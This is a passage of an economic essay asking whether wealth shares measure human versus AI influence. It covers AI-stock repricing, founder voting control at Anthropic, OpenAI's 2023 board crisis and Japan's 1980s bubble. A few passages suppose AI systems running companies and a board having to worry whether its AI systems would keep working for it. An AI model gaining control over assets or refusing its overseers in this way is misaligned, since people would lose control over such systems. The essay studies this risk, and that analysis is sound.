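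As O'Mahony's title suggests, though, the earnings may not last. A chipmaker's profits depend on AI companies' spending, and some of that spending depends on investors continuing to buy AI companies' shares. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has promised to spend far more on Amazon's services. Amazon's profits for early 2026 also included its $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic. Gains like that make a company look cheaper relative to its earnings, although they come from higher valuations of AI companies.

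Revenue growth can also stall. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On 4 December, as investors absorbed this news, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 2.37% to 24,186.78 and the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 7.81%. Nvidia had other problems that week, including a Senate hearing, and by late November its shares had already fallen about 48% from their peak. Anthropic reached its record high on the same day, so the prices of AI companies do not always move together.

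Despite crashes, technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the past 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the American market as a whole, according to a yearbook summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School. At those rates, $1 grows to about $46 in technology and about $16 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares in March 2000, just before the dot-com crash, would now be ahead of the market. But these returns are for the whole sector, and many companies in it failed. AI shares could be overpriced today even if AI justifies higher prices in 2050.

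### How a repricing changes humanity's share

Measuring humanity's share does not require settling this argument, because the effect of each possible price is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, humans run assets of 60 themselves and own an AI-run company that has assets of 40 and shares worth 60. If the share price doubles, the shares are worth 120 and total wealth rises from 120 to 180. Humans still own 100% of it by title, but their share by control falls from 60/120 = 50% to 60/180 = 33%. Human wealth has risen by 60, all of it a holding gain.

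Doubling is not an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's share price rose by about 70% between its low in late November and its close on 4 December. If the company in the example did the same, its shares would go from 60 to about 102, and the human share by control would fall from 50% to 37% in less than two weeks. If its shares instead fell to a sixteenth of their price, roughly the ratio of New Constructs' low estimate to Anthropic's latest price, the human share would rise to 94%. The human share is therefore not much use as a measure of control, because it can move between 37% and 94% without any change in who decides what.

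Even mistaken high prices can have lasting effects, because a company can buy assets with its shares. Suppose the AI-run company, while its shares are worth 120, issues new shares worth 12 and trades them for data centres worth 12 that humans had run. Humans now run 48 and the company has assets of 52, so the human share by control at book value falls from 60% to 48%. If the share price then collapses, the company still has the data centres. Its existing shareholders gave up 12/132, or about 9%, of the company to buy them. At the old price they would have given up 12/72, or about 17%.

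A bubble in AI shares could shift actual influence mainly by letting AI companies raise more money for each share they sell. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling about 980 million shares. At New Constructs' valuation of $8 a share, it would have had to sell about 10 billion. Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares to pay for its AI spending, according to Lichtenberg. People direct these companies today, so the money has not moved from humans to AI systems. If AI systems ran the companies, investors would be paying to expand what AI systems control.

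### When AI is important but AI companies are cheap

Low valuations can mislead as well. AI companies might make up only a small part of world wealth because they face strong competition, even if AI systems have considerable influence.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that businesses capture about 2.2% of the value of the innovations they introduce. Nearly all of the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. He based the figure on estimates that innovators initially capture about 7% of an innovation's value and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

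A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose an innovation is worth V a year for ever, and future amounts are discounted at 10% a year. Its total value is V/0.10. The innovator's profits start at 0.07V and shrink by 20% a year, so they are worth 0.07V/(0.10 + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives

0.07 × 0.10/0.30 ≈ 2.3%

which is close to Nordhaus's figure.

Open-weight models could push AI developers' profits down in the same way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, and companies that sell access to it have to compete on price. Suppose an open-weight model saves a business 100 and costs 2 to run, while a better closed model saves it 110 and costs the developer 3 to run. The business gains 98 from the open model, so it will pay at most 12 for the closed one, which leaves the developer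 a profit of 9. If the open model improves until it saves 108, the business will pay at most 4 for the closed model, and the developer's profit falls to 1. The developer is then worth much less, even though it still has the best model and the business now gains 106 from AI instead of 98.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average over many innovations, and AI may well be different. Developers might keep more of the value if they stay well ahead of open-weight models, or if they use their best models to run their own businesses instead of selling access to them. Investors seem to expect something like this. If Anthropic's $2.27 trillion valuation were only 2% of the value of its innovations, those innovations would be worth over $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year, and Anthropic is only one of several leading developers. Either investors expect enormous benefits from AI, or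 they expect Anthropic to keep much more than 2% of them, or the valuation is too high.

If competition does drive down AI companies' valuations, humanity's share of wealth, counted by control at market value, will rise and overstate human influence. Meanwhile, cheap AI might spread through all the businesses humans run. Their assets would still count as fully under human control, even if the people in charge had come to approve whatever the AI recommended.

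## Votes and economic ownership at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

A company's charter, the legal document that sets out its shareholders' rights, can divide control among several groups or give the votes to people who own very little of the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have all separated votes from economic ownership in some way. Humans now hold all of these rights, but the same arrangements could leave them with the profits of AI-run companies and no say in what those companies do.

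### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
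| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, but has no general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

General votes cover matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It only divides the other 49.9% among more people. Anthropic warns investors that Class A holders will generally be unable to change the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

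Anthropic's seven founders have much smaller economic stakes than voting power. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, and that together they own roughly 10%. An earlier report, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, gives a figure of about 2% for Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that he has put into charitable funds and no longer owns.

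The founders' shares were worth about $213 billion at the close on 4 December. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did so immediately, they would have about $43 billion left, or less than 2% of the company, but still have 50.1% of the general votes. They could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

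Amazon and Google, by contrast, own large stakes in Anthropic but have no general vote. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. At the same December price, the two stakes were worth more than $600 billion. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer of Amazon's shares would therefore generally get votes that Amazon lacks, but only as part of the 49.9%.

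A calculation of wealth would count Amazon's stake in full, but it would probably assign no value to the founders' Class F share, because that share pays nothing and has no market price.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to help ensure that its managers balance profit against the company's public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

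The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors, who oversee the executives. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen nothing that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

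A vacancy can also leave the trustees without a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October, before the listing, the trustees had chosen three directors and other shareholders had chosen three. The trustees had the right to choose a majority, but they had not yet filled the seventh seat. With six directors, a vote could be tied, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

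It is less clear who would win an open conflict between the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would make the employees' Class E shares important, even though the shares carry no economic rights and no vote on most matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the trust's governing agreement, which might contain further ways to override or dissolve the trust.

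### Measuring voting power

A percentage of votes is a poor measure of voting power. Suppose three shareholders have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and decisions need a simple majority. No shareholder can win alone, but any two can win together, so the one with 25% has as much voting power as the one with 40%.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, makes this precise. For each shareholder, list every combination of the others who might vote yes, and count the combinations in which this shareholder's vote turns defeat into victory. Call that count s. The shareholder's power is then

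power = s / (the sum of s over all shareholders)

The holder of 40% faces four combinations: neither of the others votes yes, only the second does, only the third does, or both do. Its vote is decisive when exactly one of the others votes yes, so s = 2. The other two shareholders also have s = 2, so each of the three has 2/6, or one third, of the power. If the largest shareholder increases its holding to 50.1%, it decides every vote alone. Its power rises from one third to 1 and everyone else's falls to zero, although only about a tenth of the votes have changed hands.

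Banzhaf developed the idea in the 1960s while studying a county board in New York State, where members from larger districts had more votes. The six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and 58 were needed to win. A motion passed if at least two of the three members with the most votes supported it and failed otherwise, so the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, had no power over the outcome.

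At Anthropic, the Class F share has all the power over general votes. The seven founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four would together own only about 5% of the company. A founder's vote is decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes. Because the founders' votes count equally, each has one seventh of the power.

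Class A holders would gain some power if a founder left. The six remaining founders could split three against three, and when no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the side with most of the Class A votes would win. If they voted as a bloc, Class A holders would be decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the founders could vote, which would give them as much power as each remaining founder. In practice they would probably have less, because the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and the founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020.

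A larger change would come if five founders left. Once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, the Class F share disappears and the Class A holders control all the general votes, even if nobody buys or sells shares. The trustees would still choose four of the seven directors.

### OpenAI's crisis in November 2023

Voting-power indices assume that whoever wins the vote gets their way. At OpenAI, the board won the vote and lost anyway.

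In 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit that ran its business through a subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could receive profits up to a limit, but the non-profit's board had legal control of the subsidiary. The board's independent directors owned no shares. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on, but it had no seat or vote on the board.

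On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company later that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did and could not vote against it.

Employees and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused and appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday night. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

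Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An independent review later found that they had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, although people still dispute what happened.

The board kept its legal powers throughout, including complete control over OpenAI's legal assets, but it could not make the researchers come to work. If it had refused to give in, which it had the power to do, it might have controlled a company with almost no staff. Most of what it stood to lose was people's skills, which the national accounts do not count as wealth.

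Microsoft's wealth as a whole gave it influence that its economic rights in OpenAI did not directly provide. Microsoft could credibly offer to hire hundreds of expensive researchers at once because it had the money to pay them and the computers they would need. A small investment fund with an identical stake in OpenAI could not have made that offer.

The employees had their own financial reasons to want Altman back. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. It is hard to say whether their threat to leave or Microsoft's offer would have succeeded without the other. Microsoft did not gain lasting formal control. It received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

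If AI systems did most of a company's work, its human employees could no longer make this kind of threat. A board facing a rebellion would have to worry whether the AI systems would keep working for it.

### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove every director, which gives it much more formal control than Microsoft despite its slightly smaller stake.

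California's attorney general, who owned no part of OpenAI, helped secure this arrangement. A memorandum between the attorney general and the company confirms the foundation's power over the board. It also gives the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have given out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where the prospect of enormous profits might influence them. To limit this, the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who formulated the strategy-stealing assumption, joined the foundation's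 board in September 2026. He observes the company's board but has no vote on it.

The chief executive or a designee still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in to change it. The 2023 board also had the legal right to overrule Altman, so the new powers are untested until someone uses them against serious opposition from staff and investors.

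### SpaceX

SpaceX, which went public on 12 June 2026 according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's SpaceX is about to make its debut on Wall Street* (2026), has a simpler structure. Regulatory filings from the years before the listing showed that Elon Musk held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The listing also concentrated power in Musk's hands, whereas Anthropic spread it among seven people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

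Musk's 79% of the votes at SpaceX and the 50.1% held by Anthropic's founders give equal power by the Banzhaf index, because each is enough to win every ordinary vote. But Musk's share of the votes was about 1.9 times his share of the equity, while the founders' share is more than five times theirs, since they have owned about 9% of the company since its listing. If a decision ruined SpaceX, Musk would bear a large part of the loss. If one ruined Anthropic, its founders would also lose a great deal of money, but other people would bear more than 90% of the loss.

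Founders usually keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 42 shares with ten votes each, and other people own 58 shares with one vote each. The founder has 42% of the equity and 420/478, or 88%, of the votes. If the company sells 50 new one-vote shares to the public, the founder's equity falls to 28%, but their share of the votes falls only to 80%. The founder loses the majority only when their stake falls below one eleventh of all the shares, or about 9%. At Anthropic, the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes as long as at least three founders stay in the founders' company, and each founder can keep a say with as little as 2% of their present shares. Three founders could therefore hold the majority with less than 0.1% of Anthropic between them.

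This kind of separation has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### What buyers pay for votes

If votes had a high enough price, market values would reflect control, and wealth share would be a better measure of influence. Economists have tested this by comparing the prices of two classes of shares in the same company that pay similar dividends but carry different voting rights. If the voting share trades at 110 and the non-voting share at 100, buyers are paying 10 for the vote, a premium of 10%.

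The economist Luigi Zingales found that voting shares traded at an average premium of about 82% over non-voting shares on the Milan stock exchange, but only about 10% in the United States. Tatiana Nenova compared 18 countries and found that the votes in a controlling block were worth almost nothing in Denmark and about half of a company's market value in Mexico. Differences in law and its enforcement accounted for much of the variation. Where the law protects small shareholders poorly, a controlling owner can take more of the company's money, so control is worth more.

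Small shareholders' votes have value mainly because someone may need to buy them to win control. At Anthropic, buying every Class A share would give a buyer only 49.9% of the general votes, so a Class A vote should be worth very little while the Class F share exists.

Even a large premium on voting shares brings a group's share of wealth only slightly closer to its share of votes. Suppose one group owns 50 voting shares and another owns 50 non-voting shares in the same company. With an American premium, the voting shares are worth 50 × 110 = 5,500 and the others 50 × 100 = 5,000. The first group has all the votes but only 52% of the wealth, or about 65% with a Milanese premium.

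A low price for votes might just mean that investors trust the people in charge. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Concentrated control may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. But the result suggests that investors who wanted only money often did well without much say. If they had wanted to change what the company did, the same returns would be little evidence of their influence.

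### Influence without votes

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still influence a company by selling their shares, refusing to invest more money or going to court.

Selling lowers the share price, which matters to managers who own shares, pay employees in them or hope to issue more. It has less effect on a company that has just raised money. Anthropic's shares fell back almost to their offer price on the second day of trading, but Zinner observes that those trades were between investors and did not reduce what Anthropic had raised. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it, on top of the roughly $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October.

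Anthropic may well need investors again, however. It has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its cash easily covers that first year but not the total. Shareholders will have little leverage if revenue grows fast enough to pay the rest, but otherwise the founders will have to offer terms that investors accept, whatever the voting rules are.

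Going to court requires much less wealth than winning a vote. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over whether its directors have balanced profit against the public purpose if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's December price, about 16,000 of its 18 billion shares would be enough. Winning the suit would be harder, because directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

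At Tesla, another of Musk's companies, a shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package, worth up to $56 billion. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. The shareholder's ability to block the package for almost two years depended on the courts and hardly at all on the size of the shareholding.

Legal pressure can also succeed where shareholder proposals fail. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, for years resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

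Funding often comes with contractual rights that shares lack. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately at the listing already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google will provide up to $10 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. Broadcom offers loans to help Anthropic pay rent on equipment that Broadcom supplies. These agreements determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay.

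Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The contracts also bind the suppliers, so a supplier cannot withdraw its chips simply because it dislikes one of Anthropic's decisions. A supplier has the most leverage when a contract is up for renewal or Anthropic needs better terms, and less if Anthropic can buy the same computing power elsewhere.

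## Japan's land and share boom, 1985 to 1992

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly for about two weeks, so it is too early to know how much influence its valuation will bring. Japan's boom in land and shares ended more than thirty years ago, and its results are much clearer. Stone and Ziemba (2012) report in *Land and Stock Prices in Japan* that the country's land was worth nearly $20 trillion in late 1991. That was more than 20% of the world's wealth, in a country with little more than 2% of the world's people. It was also about five times the value of all the land in the United States, which is some 25 times larger than Japan. The grounds of the emperor's palace in Tokyo, about three quarters of a square mile, were worth roughly as much as all of California.

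Part of the gap between Japanese and American land values came from the exchange rate. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between September 1985 and the end of 1987. At the September 1985 rate, Japanese land would have been worth two to three times as much as American land, not five times.

### The rise and the fall

The table's figures come from *国民経済計算 ストック編 1980年以降の遡及推計の概要* (2004), by the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) of Japan's Cabinet Office. They omit minor items such as mineral deposits.

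| Trillion yen, end of year | 1985 | 1990 | 1992 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1,060 | 2,455 | 2,064 | 1,369 |
| Buildings, machinery and other produced assets | 738 | 1,029 | 1,145 | 1,246 |
| Net claims on foreigners | 36 | 51 | 73 | 175 |
| National net worth | 1,835 | 3,536 | 3,283 | 2,792 |

Japan's land more than doubled in value in five years and accounted for over 80% of the increase in national net worth. Nearly all of this was a holding gain, meaning that it came from rising prices. According to ESRI's *バブル崩壊と景気後退*, the yearly gains in Japan's revaluation account roughly equalled or exceeded the country's yearly output for four years in the late 1980s.

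Shares rose even faster. The Nikkei index of Tokyo share prices rose from 13,113 at the end of 1985 to 38,915 at the end of 1989, according to *Monetary and Financial Policy*, from Japan's Ministry of Finance. By common estimates, Japanese shares then made up about 40% of the value of the world's stock markets, more than American shares did.

After inflation, the Nikkei tripled between January 1985 and December 1989, but by the middle of 1992 it was less than 20% above its starting point, according to the economist Robert Barsky. It had therefore lost at least 60% of its real value in two and a half years. In the first four months of 1990 alone, it fell by nearly 30%, as Tanabe recounts in *平成年間の不動産証券化市場の歩みと今後の展望（２）*.

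Land prices fell later and more slowly than share prices. The total value of Japan's land dropped by 16% in the two years after 1990, and by 44% in twelve years. Property in the six largest cities lost 60% to 70% of its peak value. If everything else in the world had kept its price, the fall between 1991 and 2002 would have cut Japanese land from 20% of world wealth to about 13%, even though the amount of land stayed the same.

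### How a few sales valued every plot

Privately owned land makes up about 85% of the total by value. Japan's statisticians estimate its value by multiplying the area on the property tax registers by unit prices from official surveys, as ESRI explains in *現行の土地資産額推計について*. The surveyors look at recent sales of comparable plots and the income that the land could earn. Recent sales therefore affected the estimated value of every plot, including those whose owners had no thought of selling, though less directly than the latest share trade sets a company's market value.

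Sales covered only a small part of Japan's land. In 1990, land worth ¥81 trillion changed hands in Tokyo, a record for the boom. That was about 3% of the value of all the land in Japan, not counting sales outside Tokyo. The number of sales in Tokyo had fallen by almost 30% since the middle of the decade. Some prices were already startling in July 1984, when a disused railway freight yard in the Shinagawa district sold for ¥100 billion, about three times what people then took to be the going rate.

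Most buyers used borrowed money. According to *Explaining Asset Bubbles in Japan*, a sharp increase in bank lending to the property sector set off the first price rises. Higher prices then allowed more lending, because land was the usual security for a loan.

Suppose a company owns 10 plots worth 10 each, and its bank will lend up to half the value of the land the company already has. The company borrows 50 and buys 5 more plots. If other companies do the same, prices rise. When a plot costs 20, the company's 15 plots are worth 300, so it can owe 150 in all. It borrows another 100 and buys 5 more. It now has 20 plots worth 400 and debts of 150, which looks safe. If the price then returns to 10, the plots are worth 200 and the company's net worth is 50, half what it was at the start. If the price falls to 7.5, its net worth is zero.

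The bank's collateral is also weaker than it looks, because a property company whose income depends on land prices becomes unable to repay at the same time as its land loses value. Shiratsuka calls such loans practically unsecured for this reason in *The asset price bubble in Japan in the 1980s*.

Lenders and buyers found these prices believable because they expected rapid growth. Okina, Shirakawa and Shiratsuka (2001), in *The Asset Price Bubble and Monetary Policy*, give "intensified bullish expectations" a central part in the boom. Shiratsuka reports their calculation that share prices in 1990 implied growth of about 8% a year in Japan's nominal output. Shiratsuka thinks the economy could hardly have sustained that rate with inflation so low. The 8% figure is rough because it depends on the return investors required, but few plausible assumptions would make the 1990 prices look modest.

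### Why a large holder cannot sell at the price

Even a price that reflects honest optimism may hold only for small sales. Suppose a valley has 100 identical plots, one family owns 80 of them, and a plot has just sold for 10. At that price, the family's land is worth 800. The next keenest buyer would pay 9.9 for a plot, the one after that 9.8, and so on, so that the nth buyer would pay

10 − 0.1n

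To sell n plots at a single price, the family has to lower the price to what the nth buyer will pay, so it receives n × (10 − 0.1n). If it sells all 80, it receives 2 for each, or 160 in total, which is a fifth of the valuation. The most it can raise is 250, by selling 50 plots at 5 each. If it could sell the plots one at a time and charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would get 476, but buyers who saw 80 plots coming up for sale would wait for the price to fall.

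The valuation of 800 applies the keenest buyer's opinion to all 80 plots. Barsky finds some support in Japan for theories of this kind, in which investors disagree about an asset and optimists have a large influence on its price.

Share trading also declined sharply as prices fell. In 1988, more than a billion shares were traded on an average day in the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. By 1992 the figure was 200 to 300 million, so anyone who had waited to sell a large holding faced a much thinner market as well as a lower price.

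None of this harms an owner who doesn't want to sell, and the family can still farm its 80 plots. But the argument for measuring influence by wealth assumes that owners can exchange their wealth for other things. Humans together own nearly everything today, so they are in the family's position. If they wanted to exchange most of their land and older factories for computing power owned by AI systems, they could not do so at today's prices.

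Japan as a whole could turn high land prices into other assets or goods only by selling to foreigners or borrowing from them. When a Japanese household sold land to a Japanese company, the country still had the same land and the same claims on the rest of the world. In 1990, Japan's net claims on foreigners were ¥51 trillion, or 1.4% of its national net worth. These claims came mostly from years of trade surpluses, and they kept growing while land prices fell.

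### Rockefeller Center and other purchases abroad

Japanese companies put $77.3 billion into the United States between 1985 and 1993, during a property-buying spree, according to PERE's *A retreat from Rockefeller Center*. This was only about 0.4% of what Japanese land was supposedly worth, though it was a great deal of money to the Americans who watched them buy hotels, studios and office towers.

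In the most famous purchase, the Tokyo property company Mitsubishi Estate bought 51% of the Rockefeller Group, the family firm behind Rockefeller Center in Manhattan, in 1989. This gave Mitsubishi about 14.5% of the center, as the Los Angeles Times calculated in *Rockefellers Sell Japanese Most of Realty Unit*, although headlines suggested that it now owned the center. The group had raised money from public investors in 1985 in return for rights to 71.5% of the center, so Mitsubishi had bought 51% of the remaining 28.5%. The investors' money was a mortgage that they could later exchange for ownership. Goldman Sachs, which evidently counts them as lenders, says that Mitsubishi owned 80% of the center by 1995.

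Mitsubishi expected rents at Rockefeller Center to double to $60 or $70 per square foot when leases came up for renewal in 1994. Rents reached only $30 to $40, and a fifth of the space in the local market was empty, according to The Shashi's *Taking control of the Rockefeller Group*. In May 1995, the center's owners filed for bankruptcy protection. The Rockefellers said Mitsubishi had forced the filing over their objections, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. They also said Mitsubishi had paid $1.4 billion and lost $600 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan's Investments in US Lose Jewel-Like Lustre*. Mitsubishi gave up its stake, and a group led by Goldman Sachs and David Rockefeller bought the center.

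If the Rockefeller family's account is right, Mitsubishi had real control rights, since it could put Rockefeller Center into bankruptcy against the family's wishes. But Mitsubishi wanted rent, and controlling the buildings gave it no power over how much Manhattan tenants would pay.

Other buyers had similar trouble. The construction company Aoki paid $1.5 billion for the Westin hotel company in 1988 and agreed to sell it for $561 million six years later. Sony wrote off $2.7 billion on Columbia Pictures, which it still owns. Japanese owners disposed of $8.9 billion of American property in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Shed $8.9 Billion in U.S. Real Estate in 1995*. These companies had moved their money from one overpriced market into another, so they preserved much less of their wealth than they had hoped.

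### Japanese banks and other governments

At the end of the 1980s, the world's eight largest banks were all Japanese. In 1987 and 1988, the main financial powers negotiated the first Basel agreement, which set a minimum for a bank's capital, roughly the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Japan's Ministry of Finance writes that one aim of the agreement was fair competition, which meant controlling the "excessive presence of Japanese banks".

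According to the ministry's history, the Americans had assumed minimum capital of 10% to 12% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, and the agreed figure was 8%. Japanese banks owned many shares that had risen in value. Japan wanted to count 70% of those paper gains as capital, the United States and Britain wanted to count none, and they settled on 45%.

Japan got more than half of what it asked for on this point, a fair sign of influence. However, the concession made its banks' lending capacity depend on the stock market. If the shares a bank held had risen by 100, it could count 45 as capital, within certain limits. Under the 8% capital requirement, that 45 could support about 560 in ordinary loans. If the gain disappeared, the bank lost that capacity.

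Many people expected Japan's wealth to bring it much greater power. In 1989, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita and the politician Shintaro Ishihara published *The Japan That Can Say No*, which proposed using Japan's lead in technology as leverage over the United States. The same year, *The Atlantic* published James Fallows's article "Containing Japan".

The Japanese government mostly agreed to American demands because it wanted to avoid a trade war and stop the yen from rising. It promised to expand demand at home, and the Bank of Japan cut its main interest rate from 5% to 2.5% between January 1986 and February 1987. The United States imposed punitive tariffs on Japanese goods in April 1987 anyway, and the yen kept rising. Rising land prices in Tokyo did not change Japan's reliance on American troops for its defence and on American customers for much of its trade.

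This comparison has limits. Households and companies owned the land, so the government could not simply spend it. Nobody knows how the Americans would have treated a poorer Japan, either. They might have pushed it harder, or been less alarmed and left it alone.

### Output and productive capacity

Japan's economy grew quickly in these years, but its wealth grew much faster. The value of its land rose by 132% from 1985 to 1990. Shipments from its mines and factories rose by 26.3% in the second half of the 1980s, compared with 15.5% in the first half, according to ESRI. Japan also became more important in the car industry, as its production rose by 10%, from 12.27 million cars in 1985 to 13.49 million in 1990, while American production fell from 11.65 million to 9.78 million.

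Asset values and output diverged more sharply when prices fell. Tanabe reports economic growth, after inflation, of 2.4% in 1991, 0.5% in 1992 and −0.9% in 1993. Output in 1993 was therefore about 2% higher than in 1990, although land and shares had lost hundreds of trillions of yen. Produced assets rose in value by 21% between 1990 and 2002, and the country had more buildings and machines. NLI Research Institute (2015) asks how national wealth could have fallen since 1990, from ¥3,531 trillion to ¥3,049 trillion, when Tokyo had gained new towers and railways.

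Produced assets are an imperfect measure because the accounts value them mainly at cost, so a failed resort still adds to the total for years. Companies built many golf courses and resorts that few people wanted. The government was encouraging resorts in Japan just as the stronger yen had halved the price of foreign holidays.

The fall in land prices harmed the economy because the debts remained. Banks kept lending to failing companies to avoid admitting their own losses, which left less money for growing companies, and the financial system was in difficulty for about ten years. Shiratsuka concludes that a bubble affects the economy more when it bursts than while it expands. So Japan's wealth share exaggerated its influence in 1990, but the fall in that share was an early sign of a real decline.

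### The people who sold in time

Some Japanese landowners turned the boom into lasting wealth by selling. Takashi Unayama and Hiroshi Yoshikawa (2021), in *バブル期の土地取引とキャピタル・ゲイン／ロスの帰着*, calculated how much each part of the economy gained or lost compared with not trading land after 1986. By 2003, the total value of land was back near its 1986 level, so owners who had held on ended up roughly where they began. Households had sold more land than they bought and were ¥169 trillion ahead by 2002, while companies outside finance were ¥105 trillion behind. Unayama and Yoshikawa put households' net sales between 1986 and 1991 at ¥92 trillion, whereas Japan's Cabinet Office gives ¥69.4 trillion. Both sets of figures show households selling to companies.

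Few people made large gains from selling land. Unayama and Yoshikawa estimate that about 10,000 people sold land in central Tokyo, mostly to medium-sized property companies that wanted to build offices, and gained around ¥10 billion each. About 770,000 others sold forest in the provinces, much of it for golf courses and resorts, and gained about ¥88 million each. Together they made up less than 2% of households. These averages are rough because they assume that every owner who disappeared from the land registers had sold at a profit, but tax records suggest a similar number of winners. One seller, the president of a small metalworking company, sold a 545-square-metre car park in 1985 for ¥3.86 billion and became the highest taxpayer in Japan.

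Sellers who kept their money in a bank still depended indirectly on the land market, because the banks had lent to the buyers. Their deposits survived partly because the government supported the banks, for example by injecting public money into Resona Bank in 2003.

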